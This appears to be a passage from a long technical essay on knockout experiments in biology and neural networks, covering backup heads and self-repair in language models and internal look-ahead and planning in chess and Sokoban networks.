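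A single negative interaction is harder to interpret. In the P and Q example it links genes in different pathways, but 63% of pairs of essential genes in the same protein complex also interacted negatively. Those genes were weakened rather than deleted, and a complex that tolerates one weak part may fail with two. Among non-essential genes, deleting two members of the same complex often did no more harm than deleting one, because the first deletion had already disabled the complex. The meaning of an interaction therefore depends on whether the experiment deleted the genes or only weakened them.

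Around 1,000 genes, mostly non-essential, had few interactions of either kind. Some may matter only in conditions the screen didn't include. Others may belong to families with several interchangeable members, so that removing two still leaves a working copy. Costanzo's team found unusually few interactions for one such family of transporters.

### The same checks in other networks

In a neural network, types of input correspond to growth conditions. The median yeast gene had a strong effect in only 0.6% of conditions. If part of a network is needed on the same share of inputs, a test on 100 random inputs has a 55% chance of including none of them. A better test uses inputs that seem to require the part's function.

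Setting a part's activity to zero in a trained network corresponds to a fast deletion. Removing the part and then continuing training, or training the network without it from the start, corresponds to a slow deletion. If only the fast deletion does harm, the network was using the part but could learn to work without it. A fast deletion that has no effect doesn't rule out compensation, since some language models have backup heads that take over without any change in the weights.

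Researchers could also build an interaction map for attention heads and group heads with similar profiles, as the geneticists did with genes. A map of pairs would miss the module described earlier, in which any two of five heads are enough. The Hsp90 experiment suggests getting around this by starting with a network that has already lost some of its backups. With three of the five heads gone, removing either of the remaining two would stop the behavior. It would be difficult, though, to remove enough heads to expose the module without damaging anything it depends on.

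## Do trained networks compensate for removed parts?

Unlike Lashley's rats, a network with fixed weights can't relearn after a knockout. Any ability to compensate must already be in the remaining weights, and only parts that come after the removed one can compensate, because only their inputs change.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation in a small language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small fills in a missing name. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". The model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and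 three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers and found that other heads, which had not been copying the name, began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Knocking out all three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, or 11%. Knocking out the name movers and the eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. We would expect this positive interaction from parts that compensate for one another.

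Backups are hard to find in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant head in its activity, in the model's sensitivity to that activity, and in the effect of removing it alone. Their solution is to remove a set of heads S first and then test every other head u:

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect in the intact model

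If we measure effects as damage, this is the interaction between u and S, with S treated as a single part. It takes only two tests per candidate, so we don't need to try every combination. With the name movers as S, a known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, but this did not expose the backups, so the response was specific to losing the name movers.

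The researcher still has to choose S. The module that works with any two of its five heads would go undetected unless S contained three of those heads.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups were responsible for the repair. They removed the name movers while holding the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The margin then dropped sharply, which shows that changes in the backups' outputs had been sustaining it.

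### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation on a larger scale, in Chinchilla 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed whole attention or MLP layers by replacing their outputs with those from other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's addition to the residual stream raises the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is removed and the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer might also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

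Later layers partly compensated for the removed layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which had lowered the favored word's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the knockout. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

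The name fits only part of this result. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs. Much of the lost score returned because MLPs stopped lowering it, and no other attention layer took over the removed layer's function.

It is unclear why training would protect a network against damage that never happens in normal use. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that tolerate the loss.

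### How much of the loss comes back?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They measured compensation as

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. Removing it takes away that 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model have made up 60% of the loss.

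This is a net figure, so if some later components add 0.3 after the knockout while others lose 0.3 because they relied on the removed head, the formula gives zero.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

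One source of it is normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its final scores. A head that supports the correct answer often pushes in the same direction as other components. Removing it makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the knockout and S′ the divisor after it, then

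change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without the 2% rescaling, the score would fall by 0.5, so the rescaling produces 0.29 units of self-repair even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

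Another source of self-repair is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a word's score, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If we remove the early component, the later one subtracts nothing. The score falls by 0.3x instead of x, so the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way. A few of them often accounted for much of the repair, but the neurons differed between prompts.

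Some heads do seem able to take over a removed head's task. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even in the intact network, so they don't exist only to compensate for removed heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, with the earliest one usually doing it and leaving a signal that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the task instead. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and it doesn't seem to hold for every kind of head. Induction heads, for example, don't appear to have backups.

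### A knockout as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a common explanation. In their account, parts that seem to respond to a knockout were already opposing the removed signal, and the knockout only releases them.

In one experiment, four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, classified statements as true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in a single detail. Each model had a "core" of one or two neurons with a large influence on the verdict. Replacing the core's activity with its activity on the partner statement cut the model's preference for the right verdict by 52.7% to 56.6%.

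Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the share of the effect that the core carries. But the swap both removes the core's signal and supplies the opposite one. If the damage is proportional to the change in the signal, removing the signal without reversing it would do only about half as much damage.

The dose scale makes this difference explicit. Ahmad and colleagues define the dose λ as

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

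where v is the value that the experimenter forces on the neuron, m is the midpoint between its natural values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement being tested. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4:

| What the experimenter does | Forced value | Dose λ |
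|---|---|---|
| Leaves the neuron alone | 6 | +1 |
| Sets it to the midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Swaps in its value on the false statement | 2 | −1 |
| Sets it to zero | 0 | −2 |

Setting this neuron's value to zero pushes the signal past the value for a false statement instead of removing it. Replacing the value with an average can also miss the midpoint on individual inputs. For one of GPT-2 Small's name movers, 40% of the doses from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1. Two experimenters who both believe they have removed a component may therefore have given it quite different doses, which could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

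A later unit's contribution E to the correct verdict then follows an approximately straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at a dose of zero, and the slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a positive slope a relay, because it passes on the core's signal, and a unit with a negative slope a counterweight.

One neuron in the Mistral model has an own value of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. It contributes about −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and roughly zero when the signal is reversed. After the removal, the neuron still lowers the score for the right answer, but by less than before. This recovers 0.40 of the lost score and can be mistaken for repair.

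Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The paper's abstract describes all 68 as following the straight-line law, but a nonzero slope shows only that a unit responds to the core, not that the response is linear.

They tested the shape separately by fitting lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and using them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Curves through the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error. A straight line is therefore a useful approximation, but only between −1 and +1, because the response usually levels off beyond that range. The main evidence is also limited to one task, with the answer read at a single word.

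Evidence from outside the knockouts does support the account. The more closely a unit's input weights matched the core's output, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the connection is present in the trained network even without a knockout, though the weights did not indicate whether a unit was a relay or a counterweight.

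### A switch or a counterweight?

A full knockout can't tell whether a backup has switched on or a counterweight has been released. Suppose three different units each recover 0.4 when the core's signal is removed:

| Unit | Intact (λ = 1) | Signal halved (λ = ½) | Signal removed (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight that opposes the answer | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Quiet unit that responds in proportion | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
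| Backup that switches on late | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |

Partly weakening the signal distinguishes the late backup from the other two, because the counterweight and the quiet unit respond as soon as the signal starts to fall, while the late backup does nothing until the signal falls past some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues say that finding a late backup that barely responds to the core in the intact model would count against their account, but they don't rule out that some exist.

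Averaging could conceal a backup that switches on suddenly. If it switches on at a different dose for each sentence, its average contribution over many sentences will rise smoothly and may look like a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines across 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. A decisive test would track the same unit on single sentences while changing the dose in small steps.

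They also applied their method to the name movers in GPT-2 Small, changing the dose for two of the three. Ten later heads in the known circuit could respond, and the responses of seven fit the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, seven times as steep as the next, belonged to a head already known to suppress the name the model is about to produce. Five of the others were heads Ahmad and colleagues list as backups.

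They conclude that the well-known backup behavior comes from releasing a coupling that was already active in the intact model. The evidence for a gradual response is good. But a negative slope fits both the counterweight and the quiet unit in the table, so the slopes alone don't show that the backups had been opposing the right answer. Gong and colleagues compared only the intact model with the damaged one, so their results don't show whether the backups switched on suddenly or gradually.

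Both mechanisms may operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten "retrieval" heads one by one from Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that suppress copied words suppressed them less. The experimenters then left the retrieval heads in place but cut their direct connection to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again did less, as expected if they counterbalance the retrieval heads, but the backups hardly responded. The backups must have been reacting to some other effect of the full knockout, perhaps one that reached them through other components.

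### When joint knockouts do less than expected

Removing parts together doesn't always expose hidden backups. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, the model of gene activity in individual cells whose attention heads seemed dispensable in an earlier study. This time, Kendiukhov switched off each of the 4,065 active sparse autoencoder features in one layer and recorded how features in three later layers changed. This produced about 1.39 million links, spread unevenly, with 72 features having more than 1,000 each.

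Kendiukhov then removed features in combination. Removing a pair had on average 74% of the summed effects of removing each feature alone, and removing a triplet had 59%. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and only seven were larger.

Kendiukhov calls this massive redundancy, but the interactions have the opposite sign to those of the name movers and their backups. We expect a combined effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects when features act through the same later steps, because the first removal has already caused much of the loss. Removing two features that are both essential to one step would give 50% of the sum, and removing three would give 33%. The observed ratios lie between those figures and the 100% expected from independent parts. These ratios could also arise if a later feature has little activity left to lose after the first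 removal.

The mapping was exhaustive only for single removals. The three-way tests covered eight triplets, seven of which combined features from the same biological pathway, so backups could still exist among the untested combinations. The experiment also measured changes inside the model rather than how well it performed a task.

### What compensation does to a claim of location

Compensation tends to make a localized function look distributed, because it hides the importance of the parts whose loss is compensated most. Suppose one head provides 60% of a function and two others provide 20% each. If later components restore 70% of the loss from the first head and nothing from the others, knocking out each head alone reduces the function by 18%, 20% and 20%, so the function looks evenly shared.

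This bias matters less when a few components are far more important than the rest. Rushing and Nanda point out that partial repair will then rarely change which components a researcher identifies as important, although it can still distort estimates of how much each contributes.

The self-repair formula may not detect compensation for a removed planner. It starts from a head's direct effect on the output, but a component that compares possible moves may only pass intermediate results to later layers, in which case its direct effect would be zero. If removing it leaves the choice of move unchanged, the formula gives zero self-repair whether the component was irrelevant or another planner took over completely. A researcher would have to look for the second planner, for example by removing the first and testing which other components have become more important.

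McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the component that produced it in the intact network or to the circuit that compensates when that component is removed. The answer depends on whether the claim about location is meant to explain a behavior or to identify what must be removed to stop it. A backup that contributed nothing to a particular move doesn't help explain that move. But anyone who wants to stop the network from planning has to remove the backup too, so it belongs in the minimal effective set. A counterweight affects the intact network's output, so a full explanation has to include it, but removing it would make the behavior stronger.

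## Where is look-ahead in a chess network?

Filling in a missing name doesn't require planning, so the backup heads in GPT-2 Small are little evidence of where a network would plan. Chess is a better test because the right move often depends on what happens several moves later, and an engine can check which line of play is best. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves, but its policy network can also play alone. It takes one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. A bot that used only a Leela policy network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

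*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) used knockouts and activation patching to test whether the network works out future moves internally.

The network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares the way a language model treats a word. Each square has its own residual stream, and attention heads carry information between squares. The network scores a move using only the final activity on the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

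### Choosing the puzzles

A network that can look ahead may not need to in most positions, so Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that seemed to require it. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They discarded puzzles in which a network with 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million, gave any of the player's correct moves more than a small probability. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela favored the correct move at every turn and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. That left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

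In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

This selection makes look-ahead easier to find, but it limits how far the results apply. The set includes only puzzles that Leela solves, because the researchers needed to know which line to look for. It also contains many sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17%.

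For activation patching, each puzzle also needed a similar position in which the winning move no longer worked. Jenner and colleagues made a few hundred variants of each puzzle by adding or removing one pawn, or by moving one other piece to an empty square. They kept variants that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely lowered the small network's. They then chose the one that changed the small network's output least.

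The two positions therefore differ in a detail that affects Leela but hardly affects a weak player. This rules out the simplest heuristics, but not subtler ones that only a larger network has the capacity to learn.

### The square where the follow-up lands

Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity on one square in one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the winning move:

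log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the follow-up's landing square lowered the first move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's landing square and the square they had altered. Patching these squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

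The most important square changed with depth. In the early layers it was the altered square, the only place where the two inputs differed. In the middle layers it was the follow-up's landing square, and in the late layers it was the first move's landing square, which the network uses to produce its answer. For example, the effect of moving a distant bishop shows up on h4 before it shows up on g6, as we would expect if the network evaluates the rook move before it selects the knight move.

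However, finding the information on h4 doesn't identify a part of the network that plans, because the network applies the same heads and MLPs to every square. In another puzzle, the information would be on a different square. To find the mechanism, the researchers had to look at the heads.

### One link, and 78 heads

Of the attention heads patched one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) clearly had the largest effect. A head assigns a weight to each pair of squares, which controls how much information flows from one to the other. With 64 squares, each head has 4,096 weights, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square.

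Jenner and colleagues set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to take its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. But in the puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square, setting those other weights to zero had the larger effect, so the head may do something else there.

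The link seems to deliver a result computed elsewhere in the network. It resembles the red nucleus in the rabbit experiments, which the animals needed to express the learned blink but not to form the memory. Cutting the link can stop a conclusion about h4 from reaching g6, but something must first compute what a rook on h4 would achieve.

Other heads appear to help with that. Jenner and colleagues inspected the attention patterns and found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. These 78 heads make up more than a fifth of the network's 360 and are spread fairly evenly through its 15 layers.

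When the follow-up was a rook move, the researchers blocked information flowing out of the rook's landing square in all the rook heads, except to the square the rook had come from. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4 but had more trouble representing what the rook would attack from there. The puzzles tested all had lines longer than three moves, and in 60% of them the block lowered the log odds of the best first move by at least 1.5. Blocking information from the same square in heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

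This experiment comes closest to testing look-ahead itself, because it interferes with the consequences of a move not yet played. But it cuts up to 29 heads at once, and a much smaller group might produce the whole effect. The heads probably also have simpler functions, such as tracking what the pieces attack now.

### What the probe adds

Patching shows that something on the follow-up's landing square matters, but not what it is. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier, to find that square from the network's activity. Given the first move's landing square t, the probe scores every square y:

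score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(t)) + c

Here h is the activity on a square, and U, V and c are learned. The formula is modeled on how L12H12 compares two squares. The highest-scoring square was the right one 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights.

A probe this simple can't compute chess tactics, so the trained network must have done most of the computation. The probe result makes it more likely that the patched activity concerned the follow-up move rather than some general feature of the position. Alone, it would not show that the network uses this information, which is why the patching results matter. A harder comparison would be to probe a trained network that tracks attacks and weak squares but never looks ahead, where the probe might score well above 15%.

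Together, the experiments give good evidence that in many hard puzzles the network uses information about future moves. They locate one step by which that information affects the decision, but not the whole computation.

### Other puzzles, other heads

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to lines of five and seven moves. The landing square of the fifth move mattered in most types of five-move puzzle. The landing square of the seventh move had a small effect, and a probe could barely identify that square, so seven moves seems to be near the network's limit.

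A future move's square mattered most when the opponent had just captured on one square and the player then moved to a new one, and least when the player captured the piece that had just moved. This pattern held for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism rather than having a separate one for each move. L12H12 could carry information from the fifth move's square as well as the third's.

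But L12H12 was not important in every type of puzzle. Cruz sorted the three-move puzzles by which moves share a landing square:

| Moves that share a landing square | Heads that stand out when patched |
|---|---|
| First move and reply | L12H12 |
| All three moves | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| Reply and follow-up | None |
| None | None |

In longer puzzles, L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, mattered more when it didn't. A third head, L13H3, also carried information back to the first move's square in some types of puzzle.

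A researcher who studied only checkmates after a sacrifice could easily conclude that L12H12 is where the network looks ahead. Averaging over all the puzzles would also favor that conclusion, because sacrifices are so common in the set. In puzzle types where no head stands out, the work may be spread over many heads, or a few heads may be able to substitute for one another. Patching one head at a time can't distinguish these two cases. Cruz acknowledges that the method may miss distributed effects.

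Even in the puzzles where L12H12 mattered most, patching its whole output lowered the log odds by only 0.73, far less than the 1.88 from patching the follow-up move's landing square in the full set. Either much of the information takes other routes, or later parts of the network compensate for the patch.

The important parts of a network can also change when the board stays the same. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as one of its inputs. Litman knocked out each of its 128 heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 and calculated the average depth of their effects:

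average depth = Σ (layer × effect of its heads) ÷ Σ (effect of its heads)

In this eight-layer network, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. For forks by other pieces, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. One early head kept roughly the same influence, while deeper heads gained some. The weights were the same at every rating, so a map of important heads made at one rating would have been wrong at another.

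The average also moved deeper for quiet moves and outright blunders, and it moved no further for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one, so the shift does not measure look-ahead. It is still a reason to doubt that the heads that matter in Leela's hardest puzzles also matter in its ordinary play.

### Does the network compare lines?

Search requires comparing alternatives, so following one good line is not enough. A network might recognize a promising sacrifice, check that it works, and play it without considering any other move. Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line and were careful to claim look-ahead but not search.

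Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The replies and follow-ups had to be predictable, and the two lines had to use different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the landing square of one line's follow-up often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

This is good evidence that the network has information about both lines at once, but weaker evidence that it compares them internally. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. If two moves are at 50% each and the score of one falls by 1, the other rises to 73%, even if the network evaluated the two lines separately. Cruz also found that L12H12 carried information back along each line independently, with no sign of an exchange between them.

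Lin, Jin and colleagues found a similar separation in a newer Leela network (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). They replaced its attention and MLP layers with sparse approximations, whose features are easier to interpret, and traced which features affected each candidate move. The pathways for rival moves were highly parallel and distributed, and in later layers each move's pathways converged on its starting and landing squares.

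In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defensive concerns around a pawn on g2. They selected features by removing them one at a time, so the pathways they identified may leave out any feature that has a backup.

If the network scores several lines separately and then favors the highest, that could count as a simple search under the definition used by Hubinger and colleagues. But the comparison would then happen in the output step, which every network of this kind has, whether or not it looks ahead. There might be no internal part that compares lines, in which case knockouts couldn't locate one. Cruz leaves open whether the look-ahead itself is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

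### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised 2026) studies puzzles that Leela apparently got right at first but then got wrong.

Researchers read out the network's preferred move after each layer by switching off everything the later layers would add and passing what remained to the output stage. This is a joint knockout of the later layers. The truncated networks still played sensible chess. Their Elo rating was 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13, the second-to-last layer, compared with 2268 for the full network.

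In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles and found 8,648 that met nearly the same standards of difficulty as the earlier set. In one, a winning rook sacrifice had a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in the final output, where it ranked below two safer rook moves.

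The earlier tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that look-ahead had not failed there. The square where the follow-up move lands was unusually important in the middle layers. Cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of cases. A probe identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, as expected when the correct move starts with a low probability.

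### How often was look-ahead necessary?

The network might still have found these moves by heuristics while look-ahead ran alongside. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead to be present and the correct move was still on top after layer 13. They cut links and counted how often the correct move lost its top place at that layer:

| Links cut | Correct move loses top place |
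|---|---|
| L12H12, from the follow-up's square to the first move's | 29.9% |
| L12H12, all 4,095 others | 9.8% |
| L12H12, only the strongest other link | 5.8% |
| L12H12 and L13H3, from the follow-up's square to the first move's | 44.4% |
| L12H12 and L13H3, only the strongest other link in each | 7.5% |

They call their rates lower bounds on how often look-ahead was necessary. Information about the follow-up can reach the first move's square by other routes, so a solution the network still finds after the cut may depend on look-ahead. The higher rate after cutting both heads' links supports this.

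However, some of the 29.9% probably reflects general fragility. The correct move was often only narrowly the top choice, with a median probability of 39%, so almost any disturbance could sometimes displace it. Subtracting the larger of the two L12H12 controls leaves about 20%, a more cautious minimum for that link.

Sandmann and colleagues also conclude that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12. That may be right, but counting how often the correct move loses the top place can make two independent parts look like backups. Suppose the correct move leads by 1 point and each link contributes 0.6. Cutting either link leaves the move ahead by 0.4, while cutting both puts it 0.2 behind, even though neither link has responded to the loss of the other. Comparing the drops in score from the separate and joint cuts would distinguish this case from a real backup.

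### Why the answer changes

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the override happened in the last MLP, since the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads had acted. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which would be sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

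They tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the network's activity. The direction they chose made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Adding it at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network failed 129 puzzles that it had solved without steering.

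The steering result supports the idea of a bias toward safety, but it is weaker evidence that the recovered moves came from look-ahead. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to uncover. Most of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are checks or captures, so a general push toward aggressive moves would find many of them without look-ahead.

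The training objective doesn't explain the override. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of an external search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the solution that the final layer discards. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they examined, but ran the causal tests on only one.

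Forgotten puzzles are a problem for any knockout experiment that scores only the chosen move. In these positions, the network plays the wrong move even though its earlier layers contain the solution, and a small change near the output can make it play that solution. With its look-ahead disabled, the network may play the same wrong move, so the experiment would measure no damage although the removed part had been working normally.

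## Where is planning in a Sokoban network?

Leela's policy network computes each move from scratch in a single pass. A network with memory can carry a plan from one move to the next, so researchers can watch the plan develop and erase it partway through a game. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target.

The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. Pushing a box onto the nearest target may also block the only corridor to another box. One tempting move can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck, so researchers often use Sokoban to test planning.

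In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban by trial and error. The networks earned points for pushing boxes onto targets and finishing levels, and lost a small amount for every step. They had no built-in model of the game's rules and no built-in planning procedure such as tree search.

The most successful design was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. The DRC is recurrent, so it doesn't need a separate copy of a search step for each repetition.

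The DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, so that the network could keep computing on the same board. This raised its success rate by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. They treated this benefit as a sign of planning, but a set of heuristics that improves its answer in stages might also benefit from extra time.

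### Watching a plan form

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC they had trained. They used two kinds of probe. One predicted the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off a given square. The other predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

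The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the raw board. Adding the neighboring squares' activity barely helped, so the network stores its prediction for each square at that square's position in the channels.

The box predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Some of the early routes were impossible, for example because the player couldn't get behind the box to push it, and longer routes that worked soon replaced them. The network found a way around when Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, but it sometimes kept the old route when they removed a wall to open a shortcut.

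These are chosen examples, mostly from handmade levels, but broader tests gave consistent results. Over 1,000 levels, the probes' predictions became more accurate as the network had more time to compute. Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. When the corridor was two squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the network needed three extra steps to solve at least half, as we would expect if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

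To test whether the network uses these predictions, Bush and colleagues changed them. They added a probe's direction for "never" to the squares on a short route, and its direction for the right move to the start of a longer one. For the player's route, this made the network take the longer way and still solve the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. For box routes, it worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. Adding random directions of similar size worked in at most 34%.

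The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the benefit from extra thinking time. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this is weaker evidence than the interventions, which changed the network's route in the intended way.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, extended this work to harder levels. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. They also found that the player sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step lowers the score. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles, so most probably give the network time to think. They found no sign that the network scored alternative plans and chose the best, though they had low confidence in that negative result.

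### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025; revised 2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. They found that they could read the plan directly from individual channels, without a probe. When a "push right" channel is active on a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square. They sorted all 96 channels by hand:

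| What the channel represents | Channels | Path channel? |
|---|---|---|
| Future movements of boxes | 20 | Yes |
| Future movements of the player | 10 | Yes |
| Movements in several directions | 29 | Yes |
| The next move | 8 | No |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 | No |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 | No |

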